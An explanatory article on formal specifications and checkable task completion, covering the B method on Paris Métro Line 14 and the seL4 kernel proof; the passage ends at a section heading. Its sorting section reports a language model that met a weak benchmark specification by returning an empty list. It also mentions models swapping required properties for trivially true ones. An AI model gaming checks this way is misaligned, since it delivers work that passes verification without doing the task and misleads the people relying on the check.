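# Formal specification in industry and what it shows about AI tasks whose completion can be checked

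## What a formal specification is and how it can mark a task as finished

A formal specification is a mathematical statement of what a system must do, precise enough for a tool to analyze. Most software starts from a description in ordinary prose, and programmers check whether the program meets it by running examples. With a formal specification, a machine can help them check that the program, or a design for it, meets the specification in every case. Most software companies have never worked this way. The best-documented exceptions include the Paris Métro, whose engineers proved train software using the B method; seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware) that researchers proved against its specification; and Amazon Web Services, where engineers check designs with the language TLA+ and later tools.

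A formal specification can also define precisely when work is finished. Before anyone starts, the people who order the work can choose a specification and a tool to check the work against it. The work is then finished when the tool reports that it meets the specification. We call this checkable completion. The check must be fixed before the work begins because a worker who can edit it can always pass it.

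### A sorting routine

*Djinnlang* (2026), which presents a programming language built around specifications, calls sorting the canonical example for the field. A sorting routine receives a list of numbers and must return them in increasing order. An obvious first specification is "the output is in order", meaning that no item is larger than the one after it. A routine that turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3] meets this specification, but so does one that always returns an empty list, since an empty list has no two items in the wrong order.

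A further condition closes the gap: the output must contain the same items as the input. "The same items" has to mean the same number of copies of each, or [3, 1, 3] could come back as [1, 3]. Mathematicians call a rearrangement of this kind a permutation. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) puts the two conditions together in a definition that amounts to one line. A function f is a sorting algorithm if

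for every list l: f(l) is a permutation of l, and f(l) is sorted.

That line specifies sorting without explaining how to do it. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) defines a specification of this kind as only a relation between input and output. It has a precondition, which the input must satisfy, and a postcondition, which ties the output to the input. Sorting numbers needs no precondition because any list of numbers will do. One of the paper's examples sorts only the items at positions divisible by three, so its specification needs an extra clause requiring every other item to stay where it was. That clause is a frame condition, the part of a specification that states what an operation must leave unchanged. Frame conditions are easy to forget. For example, someone asking for a sorted list is unlikely to add that the routine should leave the other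 files on the disk alone.

A language model has used the empty-list trick. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checkable proofs. One task was meant to sort a list and remove duplicates. Its specification required that an item be in the output exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the output. An empty output satisfies this because both conditions are false for every item. The model returned the empty list and proved that this met the specification, and the checker accepted the proof. The file contained an example of the intended answer, but only in a comment, which the checker ignores.

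A machine can check whether work meets a specification, and in that case the checker did so correctly. But people must judge whether the specification says what they want, because what they want is not written down anywhere else for a machine to check against. When Bursuc and colleagues reviewed a sample of successful solutions by hand, they judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated from their originals. They remark that these were still valid tasks, though not the intended ones.

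Tools can help judge a specification. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* tests a specification with pairs of inputs and outputs. A model should be able to prove that a correct output satisfies the specification, but not that a deliberately corrupted one does. This test would catch the empty list, but somebody still has to know which outputs are correct. When the specification is derived from the program itself, nobody has supplied that knowledge. For example, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) contains a specification for a sorting routine, derived from the shape of the code, that requires only that the output be as long as the input, so a routine that returned the list unchanged would pass.

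Sometimes people know what they want but cannot put it into mathematics. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), from the newsletter Computer Things, gives the example of leftpad, a small routine that adds characters to the front of a text until it reaches a given length. Programmers have published many proofs that their versions are correct. The proofs show that the result has the right length, for some definition of length. But users want the text to look aligned on the screen, which depends on the alphabet and perhaps on the font, and it isn't clear how to express that as a formula.

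### Describing a program as it runs

The sorting conditions so far concern only the input and output. Suppose the routine passes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, until a pass makes no swaps. A swap neither adds nor removes items, so the list always holds the original ones. This is an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach.

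A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. For instance, a sorting routine must never return a list that is out of order, and it must never write outside the memory set aside for the list. A routine that runs forever meets both requirements without sorting anything, as does one that always returns an empty list. To rule out the routine that runs forever, the specification needs a liveness property, which is a requirement that something good eventually happens. In this case, the routine must eventually return.

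A proof of functional correctness shows that a program behaves as specified for every possible input. Testing usually cannot show this. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues give the example of a one-line program that divides the smaller of two whole numbers by the larger. Testing it on 4 and 2, then on 8 and 16, runs every part of the program without trouble, but on 0 and −1 it divides by zero. A human tester would think of that case, but nobody can be sure of having thought of every such case in a program of thousands of lines.

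Large systems usually need more than one description, from a short statement of purpose down to the code. Refinement is a relation between two descriptions in which the more detailed one does nothing the more abstract one forbids. Imagine sorting customers by surname when two of them are called Smith. The specification allows the Smiths in either order; a program that always keeps the earlier customer first has settled a choice that the specification left open, and so refines it. (Such freedom is not always welcome. In *Djinnlang* the implementer has to prove that the comparison puts any two different items in a definite order, so that only one output is possible.)

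Every proof about a running program depends on environment assumptions, which are unproven assumptions about hardware, users or other software. The proof about the sorting routine assumes that there is enough memory, that the compiler translates the routine faithfully, and that no other program changes the list while it is being sorted. Computer Things points out that any of these assumptions can become false long after the proof is complete.

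### Three ways to get a "yes"

One kind of tool reads a program together with its specification and generates proof obligations, which are mathematical statements that a person or program must prove before the code counts as correct. For the swapping routine, one obligation would be that if the list held the original items before a swap, it still holds them afterwards. Another would be that the list is in order if a full pass makes no swap. In languages such as Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver tries to prove the obligations, and the programmer adds hints where it fails. A "yes" means that every obligation has a proof, so the program meets its specification on all permitted inputs, as long as the tool generated the right obligations and the environment assumptions hold. A "no" may mean that the program is wrong, or only that the solver failed to prove a true obligation.

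Model checking is the automatic exploration of every reachable state of a finite model to see whether a property can fail. To check the sorting routine, one might allow lists of up to four numbers, each between 1 and 4, which gives 341 possible starting lists, and let the tool follow the routine through every step from each of them. If the programmer forgot to repeat the pass, the tool would return a counterexample trace, the sequence of steps that shows how the property fails: [3, 2, 1] becomes [2, 3, 1], then [2, 1, 3], and there the routine stops, with 2 ahead of 1. If the tool finds no counterexample, then no state of this model breaks the property, but a model that is too small can miss a fault. Had the model allowed only lists of two numbers, the faulty routine would have passed, because a single pass sorts two items.

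A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq, is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Traditionally a person writes the proof, with some automatic help. Klein and colleagues stress that this takes human creativity, but that the method is not limited to finite models or to particular kinds of property. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and holds for lists of any length. A reader can find out what has been established by studying the theorem and the definitions, without reading the proof. However, proof assistants let users mark a step as "accept this for now", and a proof that still contains such a mark does not establish that step. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen the AI models' answers for these marks and stop the models from replacing the required property with one that is trivially true.

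### Why the end of a task matters for AI

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pictures advanced AI as a collection of services that perform bounded tasks, rather than a single agent pursuing goals across the whole future of the world. In a 2018 EA Global talk of the same name, Drexler had described such services as working "in bounded time with bounded resources". The report's standard example is translation, where the task ends once the system has turned the input text into output text. Drexler characterises bounded objectives by their purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects, and argues that strong optimisation for such an objective can make a system safer, since activity outside the task uses resources without advancing the objective. This approach needs a way to tell when a task is finished. A time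 limit can stop the work, but it doesn't show that the task has been completed. A formal specification can provide that test wherever somebody is able to write one. Drexler does not require one, and observes that nobody building translation systems has a formal specification of what it means to translate; the training data and the scoring define the task implicitly. It therefore remains an open question how many AI tasks could have a formal test of completion.

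### The objection of 1979

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), made the classic case against proving programs correct. They argue that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, retold it in their own terms, generalised it and used the result elsewhere, not because a chain of formal logic leads to it. Even then, errors can survive for years before other mathematicians correct them. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw.

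Proofs of programs get none of this attention. They are long and shallow, running to dozens of pages for a tiny program, and nobody would read one for pleasure or show it to a friend. So people can only take them on faith or ignore them.

De Millo and colleagues accepted proofs of small algorithms but denied that the method would scale. An algorithm's specification is short and may stay the same for centuries, while a production system's specification can be nearly as big as the system and changes daily. They mention the payroll of the French national railway, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. If one line of the program changes, there is no reason to expect the old proof to still apply. They also imagined an automatic verifier that takes in 300 lines of code and returns 20,000 lines of proof with the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would then know that the program was formally correct,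 but not how reliable it was or what would happen outside its limits. They predicted that no real program would ever get that message.

The evidence for all this was thin. The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on De Millo et al Paper*, a teaching note, describes it as informal argument from experience plus one short example of an ugly formula. Some readers found it sufficient. Allan Pomerantz, a manager of business computing, wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* that the article had explained why he should not look for formal proofs of his company's programs. Forty years later, Lipton (2019) reported in *A Polemical Overreach?* that an editor was reprinting the paper as a classic, and that one of the editor's colleagues had accused the paper of polemical overreach.

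The argument's complaint that nobody reads the proofs is much weaker once a proof assistant checks them, since people can then spend their attention on the specification and on the checker, which many projects share. Two other points hold however good the tools become. Requirements begin as informal ideas in people's heads, so the step to a formal specification is also informal, and no proof can cover it. And you learn little from checking a program against a specification if one was adjusted to fit the other, as happens when a tool derives the specification from the code.

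The claim that "VERIFIED" would never appear is a prediction about real systems, so it could turn out to be wrong. In 1979 De Millo and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet verified a single working system, not even a Cobol program that prints checks. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, now writes that the verification of computer systems "has become practical", and names Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia among the firms where it is essential. To learn what these firms proved and what it cost them, one has to look at particular systems.

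## The Paris Métro: train software proved with the B method

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened on 15 October 1998 with driverless trains. Computers on board and beside the track work out where each train is, how far it may go and when it must brake. Matra Transport International, which later became part of Siemens, built this control system, called Météor, for RATP, the public authority that runs the Métro. Matra wrote the safety-critical part of the software with the B method, in which engineers first describe the software using sets and logic, then turn the description into a program step by step, proving each step correct. RATP's interest in proof began with an earlier project, in which the proving started only after the programmers had written the code.

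### SACEM and the demand for proof

SACEM is a train protection system for the RER A, a suburban railway that crosses Paris. *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems* (Dehbonei and Mejia, 1994) describes it as the first French signalling system in which software played a major part in safety. It was meant to let trains run every 2 minutes instead of every 2.5, at no extra risk. RATP could test the software, but Pelhate, who headed RATP's safety software workshop, recalls in *B* (2001) that nobody could be certain the tests were sufficient. The specification was also ambiguous, and the engineers had no good way to judge whether it was complete.

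So engineers wrote a formal specification for a program that already existed and tried to prove that the program met it. Jean-Raymond Abrial, the inventor of B, took part. Bonvoisin (2017), in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, reports that the work turned up about 20 unsafe scenarios in more than 60,000 lines of code, and that the engineers corrected them before the system entered service. Pelhate speaks of about 20 errors in design and coding, presumably the same ones, and adds that they delayed the opening by a year. (The accounts differ on the notation. Bonvoisin names Z, an older language that Abrial had started, while Dehbonei and Mejia, who worked for the manufacturer GEC-Alsthom, name B.)

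RATP then asked for formal methods in its tender for Line 14, which was unusual and seems to have been decisive. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) draws on 25 years' experience at CLEARSY, the company that develops the main B tool. In CLEARSY's experience, industry adopts formal methods only if a standard or a customer requires them, or if they make some process about ten times faster. The paper attributes their use on Line 14 to the customer's requirement.

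At that point the only tool for B was a prototype that Alsthom had developed for its own use, and it wasn't fit for a project of this size. Lecomte's earlier *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2009) reports that RATP spent several million euros turning the prototype into a product, Atelier B, and that one person at first made the decision to fund it. RATP ended up with about as many people checking the process and the documents as the contractor had engineers producing software. Estimates of the cost of proof on Line 14 should include these people, but the published ones generally don't.

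### From requirements to Ada

*Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) explains that the work began with a functional specification for the whole system, written in ordinary language. The engineers divided it among three kinds of device: a computer in each train, computers for the sections of track, and one for the whole line. For each device they wrote a technical specification of the software, also in prose, and then modelled it in B.

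A B model consists of modules called abstract machines. Each machine has variables, an invariant, and operations that change the variables. Dehbonei and Mejia describe how their own teams arrived at the invariants on other railway projects. The safety team studied which states of the system could lead to an accident and wrote down constraints in words, and the design team then put these into mathematics. One of their examples is the rule that a train going too fast must brake:

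current_speed > maximum_allowed_speed ⇒ emergency_brake = TRUE

The arrow means "implies".

The machines at this level make up the abstract model. Engineers then refine it into a concrete model, whose data and instructions an ordinary programming language can express. *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021), a set of slides on the later driverless shuttle at Roissy airport, gives an example. The abstract model contains a set called occupied_blocks, which holds every section of track where a train may be. Ada has no convenient way to store such a set, so the concrete model uses a table with one entry per block, TRUE or FALSE. A formula links the two: the set consists of exactly those blocks whose entry is TRUE. If an operation adds block 7 to the set, its concrete version writes TRUE in entry 7, and the engineers must prove that the formula still holds.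 It does, because the blocks marked TRUE are now the old ones and block 7.

Refinement also settles choices that the abstract model left open, such as the order of two actions. After enough steps, the model uses only B0, a restricted part of B so close to a programming language that a tool can translate it into Ada. Dehbonei and Mejia's version allowed no pointers, no memory allocated while the program runs and no floating-point numbers. The proofs would not have covered later changes to the Ada code, and according to Abrial, in *Formal Methods*, the Line 14 engineers did not modify it.

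### A small machine with doors

A toy example shows what the engineers had to prove. Take a machine with two variables. The speed is a whole number, zero or more, and the doors are either open or closed. The invariant is that the train stands still whenever the doors are open:

doors = open ⇒ speed = 0

The machine starts with speed = 0 and doors = closed, and this satisfies the invariant. Now add an operation, accelerate, which sets speed to speed + 1. The tool has to generate a proof obligation for it: if the invariant holds before the operation, it must also hold afterwards. To write down "afterwards", the tool takes the invariant and replaces each variable that the operation changes with its new value. Only the speed changes here, so speed becomes speed + 1 and the obligation reads:

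(doors = open ⇒ speed = 0) ⇒ (doors = open ⇒ speed + 1 = 0)

Nobody can prove this, because it is false. When a train is waiting at a platform with its doors open and its speed at 0, the left-hand side is true but the right-hand side is false, because the doors are open and speed + 1 is 1, not 0. The operation therefore lets a train drive off with its doors open. An engineer working with the prover would see it stop at the goal 1 = 0, with "doors = open" among the assumptions, which points to what is missing.

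The repair is a guard, a condition that must be true before the operation may happen. In this case the guard is doors = closed. Abrial gives the general rule, which is that one may assume both the invariant and the guard, and must show that the invariant holds after the action. The obligation becomes:

(doors = open ⇒ speed = 0) and doors = closed ⇒ (doors = open ⇒ speed + 1 = 0)

This one is easy to prove. If the left-hand side is true, the doors are closed, so "doors = open" is false. An implication whose condition is false is always true. The proof does not depend on the speed, so it covers every speed.

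An operation that opens the doors has the reverse problem. The doors are open afterwards, so the obligation is to prove that speed = 0. The invariant does not guarantee this, because a train with closed doors may be moving at any speed. The operation therefore needs speed = 0 as its guard. The program must also ensure that the guard is true when the operation starts. When one B module calls another, the tool generates a further obligation to prove the guard at the point of the call, and the calling module's proof fails if the guard might be false there.

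Deleting the invariant would be a quicker way to get rid of the failed obligation. Every proof would then succeed, but the train would be as dangerous as before. Even the correct version lets the doors open whenever the train is standing still, including in a tunnel between two stations. To forbid this, the engineers would need to add a variable for the train's position and another invariant, but no proof will fail if they leave these out. The variable called doors is also just a value in a computer's memory, and it matches the real doors only if the sensors and wiring work.

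### When the Line 14 software was finished

Behm, Benoit and colleagues (1999), in *Météor*, the builders' own report, give the size of the real thing. The safety-critical software came to 115,000 lines of B, from which the translator produced 86,000 lines of Ada. The tool generated 27,800 proof obligations, which the builders call lemmas. It proved 81% of them automatically, and 92% once the builders had customised it. Engineers proved the remaining 2,254 interactively, which means that a person guided the prover through the argument. (RATP's own accounts put the Ada at 150,000 lines. Boulanger and Gallardo explain that this total includes the data as well as the code.)

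Abrial's figure of 7.1 person-months for the interactive proofs is an estimate, not a record of hours worked. It assumes 15 proofs per person per day and 21 working days a month. It excludes writing the models, which at Roissy took far more effort than the interactive proofs.

The builders used the share of obligations proved automatically as a quality gate, with thresholds of 90% and 80%. A proof done by hand is just as valid, but somebody has to spend time on every obligation the tool cannot prove. Such an obligation may also be one that nobody can prove, which Dehbonei and Mejia treat as a sign of a possible error in the model.

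Matra also had written conditions under which development "is considered as finished". A tool can report whether some of them are met. It generates all the proof obligations, for the consistency of each machine and for each refinement, and every one must be proved. Boulanger and Gallardo confirm that all 27,800 were. This comes close to checkable completion, because a program reports how many obligations remain open and the engineers cannot dispute the count.

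The proof obligations did not exist before the work began, because the tool derives them from the B model, which Matra's engineers wrote themselves. The engineers could not fake a proof, but deciding what had to be proved was an ordinary part of their work. The number of open obligations was therefore a meaningful measure of progress only if people outside the team had good reason to trust both the model and the rules that the prover used.

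### What the proofs did not cover

The builders judged that the hardest part of validation was checking the abstract model against the prose requirements. Lecomte explains that railway requirements are full of jargon, and that a sentence of two or three lines can become a full page of logic once an engineer has made the jargon explicit. Only specialists can tell whether the two mean the same thing, and specialists make mistakes. As an example of an error that a proof does not catch, Lecomte mentions an automatic pilot on an unnamed metro line that could not stop a train at a platform because of an error in its specification.

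Abrial puts much of the blame on the requirement documents. He once saw a huge one for an aircraft alarm system that left out the requirement that the system not give false alarms. Its writers replied that everybody knew that. Line 14 fared better because its engineers wrote a requirements document specially for it. At Roissy, engineers adapted the document from a shuttle at Chicago's O'Hare airport, which caused a number of problems that they noticed only when they tried to build the model.

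RATP looked for such errors itself instead of relying on the builder. Its own team modelled each safety function again in a different notation, ASA+. The team derived more than 5,000 tests from these models and ran them on the real equipment, connected to a simulator of the trains and track. Boulanger and Gallardo report that this work produced 400 criticisms of the specifications on grounds of safety. Proving the code could not have led to these criticisms, because a proof shows only that the code meets its specification.

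The prover was a second source of doubt. When it got stuck, engineers could add a rule such as "if a is at most b, then a × c is at most b × c". That rule fails when c is negative, and with a false rule the prover can prove false obligations. Some of the rules that engineers added on Line 14 were wrong. According to Lecomte, RATP had a separate prover built to validate most of the rules, a committee worked through the rest by hand, and a third, very small prover checked the second one. On a later project, according to the Roissy slides, engineers added 290 rules. The separate prover validated 243 of them, and people had to help with the other 47 or validate them entirely by hand.

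According to Abrial, only about one third of the software for both Line 14 and Roissy was written in B, and the rest had no proofs. Proving the proof obligations ensures that B modules call each other correctly, but engineers have to check the connections between B code and other code by ordinary means. Some of the code outside B matters for safety. For New York's Canarsie line, Siemens Transportation Systems (2007) listed three exceptions to its rule of developing every vital function in B: low-level input and output, the configuration files, and the main loop that keeps the program running. Pelhate adds that B did not deal with real-time behaviour. This was tolerable on Line 14 because the B software was a single task that ran from start to finish and then started again.

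The Line 14 engineers kept the program generic and put the description of the track and trains in separate files, so a proved program could still have worked from wrong data. Matra had a tool that converted the original data into the form each device needed. RATP's team built another that reconstructed the original data from the result, and compared the two versions. Boulanger and Gallardo write that this step alone identified a great many errors. Railway engineers have since applied B's notation to the problem. They write each rule that the data must satisfy as a formula, and a tool looks for exceptions. Lecomte and colleagues report that on other projects people used to take more than six months to check 100,000 items against 1,000 rules, and that the computation now takes minutes once somebody has written the rules formally. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026)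 applies the same idea to trackside data for the European train control system.

A proof about a program assumes that the machine executes it correctly. Line 14 ran its B software on the Vital Coded Processor, which attaches a check code to every value and computes with both. If a hardware fault corrupts a result, the value and its code no longer match, and the equipment can fall back to a safe state. *Vital Software* (Dollé, 2006) reports that Siemens uses proof to cover the steps from the specification to the code, and the coded processor to catch errors at run time, including those caused by a faulty compiler. The coded processor does not protect against a mistaken specification, because a computer that correctly executes the wrong instruction still produces valid check codes.

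### How good is the evidence?

Behm and colleagues report that nobody found a bug in the proved software during later testing or the first months of operation. The engineers had done no unit tests, which check each small piece of code separately. According to Abrial, they ran global tests instead, which all succeeded. In 2009 Lecomte wrote that the software was still at version 1.0 and that nobody had yet found a bug. Leuschel (2021), in *New Ways of Using Formal Models in Industry*, makes the slightly stronger claim that the software had not caused a single issue.

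These statements are less independent than they look. The first comes from the people who built the system. Lecomte works for the company that sells the tool, and Leuschel's history draws on an article he co-wrote with Lecomte. None of the statements explains who was looking for bugs after 1998, or what would have counted as one.

RATP's own results are harder to reconcile with a spotless record. Besides the 400 criticisms of the specifications, Boulanger and Gallardo list 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, spread over three versions, and note that the builder corrected all the safety-critical ones before releasing the last version. They do not say what kinds of anomaly these were. RATP's team worked in parallel with the developers, so it may have been looking at code whose proofs were not yet complete. It may also have found places where the code did exactly what its specification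 required but the specification was wrong. Either way, the builders' claim of "no bugs" would still be true in the sense they meant, that nobody found a bug after the proof was complete. But the claim would then mean only that the finished code matched its specification, and RATP, which checked everything twice, would deserve a good part of the credit for the finished system. In April 1998 Claude Hennebert of RATP made the more modest claim that the software was "almost perfect the first time", which CLEARSY still quotes.

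It is also unclear how much of the success was due to B. The builders compared the software only informally with their earlier work, and no second team wrote the same software in the conventional way. Line 14 also had a requirements document written for the purpose, an unusually attentive customer and several million euros' worth of new tools. The effects of these factors cannot be separated from the effect of B in a single project. The project does refute the prediction De Millo and colleagues made in 1979 that no real program would ever come back marked as verified.

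The same difficulty affects the claims about cost. Pelhate judged in 2001 that software written in B cost about as much as software developed and validated conventionally, and was of higher quality. Essamé and Dollé, in *B in Large-Scale Projects* (2006), assert from Siemens's experience that B is cheaper over the whole process from specification to validation. That is plausible, because B replaces unit testing, which is slow and expensive, but it is also a manufacturer's opinion of its own method. *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a review of verification in practice, cites a European study that calculated the benefits of formal methods on the railways at about five times the costs, but this is a projection.

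The Roissy slides are more useful because they break down the effort. The abstract model took 55% of the total, and a third of that share went on studying the documents and asking questions about them. The concrete model took 24%. Proof for both models together took roughly a quarter of the total. So even on a project whose selling point was proof, the engineers spent most of their time on other work, including a good deal on finding out what the customer wanted.

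### Later lines

Siemens kept using B after Line 14 and automated more of the work. In the Roissy project, a tool did much of the refinement automatically, writing 118,000 of the model's 184,000 lines. Automating the refinement made the proofs easier, but the resulting Ada code was about 10% less efficient. The table compares Abrial's figures for the two projects with those that Lecomte and colleagues give for a typical on-board train protection program.

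| | Line 14 (1998) | Roissy shuttle (2007) | Typical on-board software (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 | about 100,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 | 23,000 |
| Proved interactively | 8.1% | 3.3% | 17% |

The last row shows that progress was not steady. Twenty years after Line 14, engineers on an ordinary project still had to guide the prover through about one obligation in six and add some 3,000 rules. Part of the difference may come from what the software computes. The Roissy program is mostly logic about which blocks are occupied, whereas an on-board program also has to calculate braking curves from the slope of the track.

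In 2006 New York's Canarsie line began to use Trainguard MT, a Siemens system in which trains report their positions by radio and which Le Rail (2007) called the company's flagship. Essamé and Dollé write that Siemens had used B for all the vital software in its systems since Line 14, including this one. In Paris, RATP then converted Line 1 from trains with drivers to automatic operation without closing the line. Siemens again wrote the software in B, and CLEARSY reviewed it for RATP. CLEARSY's engineers critically reread the models, checked the rules that Siemens had added to the prover, and reran the proofs. Proofs have an advantage over most other evidence of quality because an outsider can repeat the check with little effort.

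Alstom is probably the largest user of B today. Lecomte and colleagues report more than 100 metro lines and a quarter of the world market for radio-based train control for its Urbalis 400 system. Both figures come from the vendor of the tool Alstom uses, but Leuschel's *Programming in B* (2024) also gives around 100 lines.

RATP never adopted B for everything. It tried B for interlocking, the equipment that sets the points and signals and keeps conflicting routes apart, and judged it not fully adequate. Bonvoisin explains that the language was too far from what signalling engineers know and that no supplier built computerised interlocking with it. RATP chose a graphical notation and model checking instead. Suppliers of some of its later train control systems also used other tools. Since 2010, RATP has run its own proofs on suppliers' software, whatever language it is written in, and Bonvoisin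 reports that these have revealed unsafe scenarios nobody expected.

Engineers have also used B to check whether the specification itself is safe. From late 2010 to the end of 2012, CLEARSY worked on proving that the design of the whole system for Line 7 of the New York subway ruled out collisions, derailments and excess speed. It used Event-B, a variant of B for systems that include equipment and operating procedures as well as software. Lecomte and colleagues recommend writing separate models, each one or two pages long, so that people who are not experts in the notation can follow the reasoning. This narrows the gap that the Line 14 builders found hardest to close, though somebody still has to decide what the equipment and staff can be relied on to do.

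Sources disagree on whether the original Line 14 software is still running. Siemens Mobility (2024) announced that it had replaced the 26-year-old Météor system with Trainguard MT, and its *Metro line 14 in Paris* dates the first passengers under the new system to 26 February 2024. Two days after the announcement, as the line reached Orly airport in June 2024, CLEARSY published *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), which claims that the software first developed with B "continues to guarantee the safety and reliability of this critical system". Siemens's account is the better one because Siemens did the replacing, and it gives the original software a working life of a little over 25 years.

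The Siemens announcements do not mention how its engineers wrote the new software. They very likely used B, given the company's stated practice, and Leuschel describes the recent installation on Line 4 as a descendant of the Line 14 product. Siemens Mobility (2025) says that Lines 1, 4 and 14 use the same system. The company will also install it on Line 13, where the first driverless trains are due at the end of 2032. CLEARSY's claim may therefore be right about the method, but the program that Behm and colleagues described in 1999 no longer drives the trains.

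## The seL4 kernel: proving an operating-system core against its specification

Unlike the Line 14 software, which has one job, an operating-system kernel has to serve programs that nobody has written yet, some of them hostile. It runs with unrestricted control of the hardware, so a single mistake in it can corrupt anything on the machine. A microkernel is a kernel reduced to the functions that cannot work outside it. It keeps programs out of one another's memory, shares out processor time and passes messages between programs. File systems, networking and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs, so a driver can crash without crashing the rest of the system.

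seL4 is a microkernel of about 8,700 lines of C. According to the seL4 Foundation's *History*, the project began in 2004, when the kernel designers Gernot Heiser and Kevin Elphinstone teamed up with Gerwin Klein, who led the proof. They worked at NICTA, an Australian research institute. They wanted a proved kernel that was at most 10% slower than the fastest kernels of the time. An earlier attempt had produced a very slow kernel. In the late 1970s, as Klein and colleagues recount, a team at UCLA completed 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs for a secure version of Unix in five person-years, and the simplifications that the proof required made the kernel about ten times slower.

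A program on seL4 can use an object, such as a region of memory or a message channel, only if it holds a capability for that object. A capability is an unforgeable token for one object, together with a list of what the holder may do with the object.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

The team described the kernel three times in the proof assistant Isabelle. The 4,900-line abstract specification defines the behavior of each system call (a request from a program to the kernel) and the format of its arguments and error codes. It describes the kernel's data as sets, lists and functions, and leaves a choice open wherever more than one result would be correct.

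The executable specification, at 13,000 lines, describes how the kernel does these things. The designers wrote a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. They could also connect the prototype to a hardware simulator and run real programs on it, which let them try out a design before proving anything about it. But Haskell programs need a support system much bigger than seL4 itself, and the way it reclaims memory is unsuitable for real-time work. So programmers rewrote the kernel by hand in C, which took about two person-months.

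The C code is the third description. Another tool translates it into Isabelle, using a formal definition of C that treats memory as plain bytes.

On Line 14, a translator produced the final Ada code from the last B model. The seL4 programmers wrote the C themselves so they could tune it for speed, and then had to prove that it matched the model. The Haskell translator did not need to be trustworthy, because the final theorem links the C code to the abstract specification, and the executable specification is only an intermediate step in the proof.

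### Matching every step

The theorem is a refinement, and Klein and colleagues prove it by a method called forward simulation. Think of each description as a machine that moves from state to state. The team defines a relation R that holds between an abstract state and a concrete state when the two represent the same situation. Then they prove the following:

If R(σ, s) holds and the concrete machine can move from s to s′, then the abstract machine can move from σ to some σ′ such that R(σ′, s′) holds.

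If the two machines start in related states, this rule applies again after every step, so every run of the concrete machine, however long, has a matching abstract run. The abstract machine may also be able to do things that the concrete one never does.

The scheduler shows how this works. It chooses which thread, meaning a running program or part of one, runs next. The abstract version, which is five lines long, collects all the threads that are ready to run, then switches either to any one of them or to the idle thread, which does nothing. The executable version has a queue for each priority. It searches the queues from the highest priority down, removing any thread it finds that cannot run, and takes the first that can.

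Suppose a keyboard driver with priority 7 is waiting for a key press, while a video player with priority 5 and a backup program with priority 3 are both ready. The abstract scheduler may switch to the player, the backup or the idle thread. The executable scheduler starts at priority 7, removes the blocked keyboard driver from the queue, then moves down the priorities and switches to the player. This switch matches the abstract step that picks the player. Removing the driver from its queue needs no matching step, because the abstract scheduler has no queues. If a bug made the kernel switch to the blocked driver instead, no abstract step would match and the proof could not be completed.

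A second proof of the same kind links the C code to the executable specification. In the C code, the queues are linked lists in memory, so the team also had to show that it never follows an invalid pointer. Together, the two proofs establish that the C code refines the abstract specification.

A scheduler that always chose the idle thread would also refine the abstract version, though the computer would never do any work. This resembles the sorting routine that always returns an empty list. The abstract specification alone therefore doesn't guarantee that any program ever gets processor time. The executable specification rules out this scheduler by fixing the order of the search, which the C code must follow.

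The proof covers every program that could run on the kernel, because the model lets a user program change its own memory in any way. The team also proved a liveness property, that every system call finishes, so the kernel cannot get stuck in an endless loop.

In the proof between the two specifications, matching the steps took less work than proving invariants, which took 80% of the effort. The team proved more than 150 invariants across the project, and every operation in the kernel has to preserve each of them. For example, before the kernel reuses a region of memory, it must check that nothing in the region is still in use. Searching the whole memory would be slow, so the kernel only looks at a tree that records which capabilities came from which, and checks whether the region's own capability has any descendants. This shortcut works because of two invariants: any object in use has a capability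 somewhere, and a capability for an object inside the region always descends from the region's capability. So if the region's capability has no descendants, there are no capabilities for anything inside the region, and nothing inside it is in use.

### Zero sorries

In Isabelle, a user can write "sorry" in place of a proof to leave it out for now. The seL4 team stated hundreds of theorems this way so that people could work on them in parallel, and counted how many sorries were left. The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that this was an imperfect measure of progress, because the count could rise while the work was going well, as people discovered new properties they needed to prove. On 29 July 2009 the team removed the last sorry, somebody taped a sheet of paper reading "0 sorries" to a monitor, and the project was considered finished. Heiser told other kernel developers in mid-August, in *seL4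 kernel is formally verified* (2009).

The seL4 proof is better evidence of completion than Line 14's count of open proof obligations. Its final theorem is short, and the team published the code and proofs in 2014, so anyone can check them with Isabelle. The team also knew from the beginning that the theorem had to show that the C code refines the abstract specification.

The team that had to meet the abstract specification also kept changing it. The first proof led to about 300 changes in it and 200 in the executable specification. About half of the changes fixed bugs in the design, and the others made the proof more convenient. The second proof led to 78 more changes in the specifications, of which 34 exposed limits that users needed to know about, such as the maximum size of an identifier. The team had good reasons for these changes, and the specification still had to describe a kernel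 that real programs could run on. But the count of unproved steps would also have reached zero if somebody had weakened the specification. A stricter check would have required someone else to approve each change.

"Finished" also applied to one version of the kernel on one type of processor. In March 2013, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, Klein gave a talk entitled "When are we done with OS verification?" (Trustworthy Systems is the research group that built seL4, now at the University of New South Wales.)

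### Counting the work and the bugs

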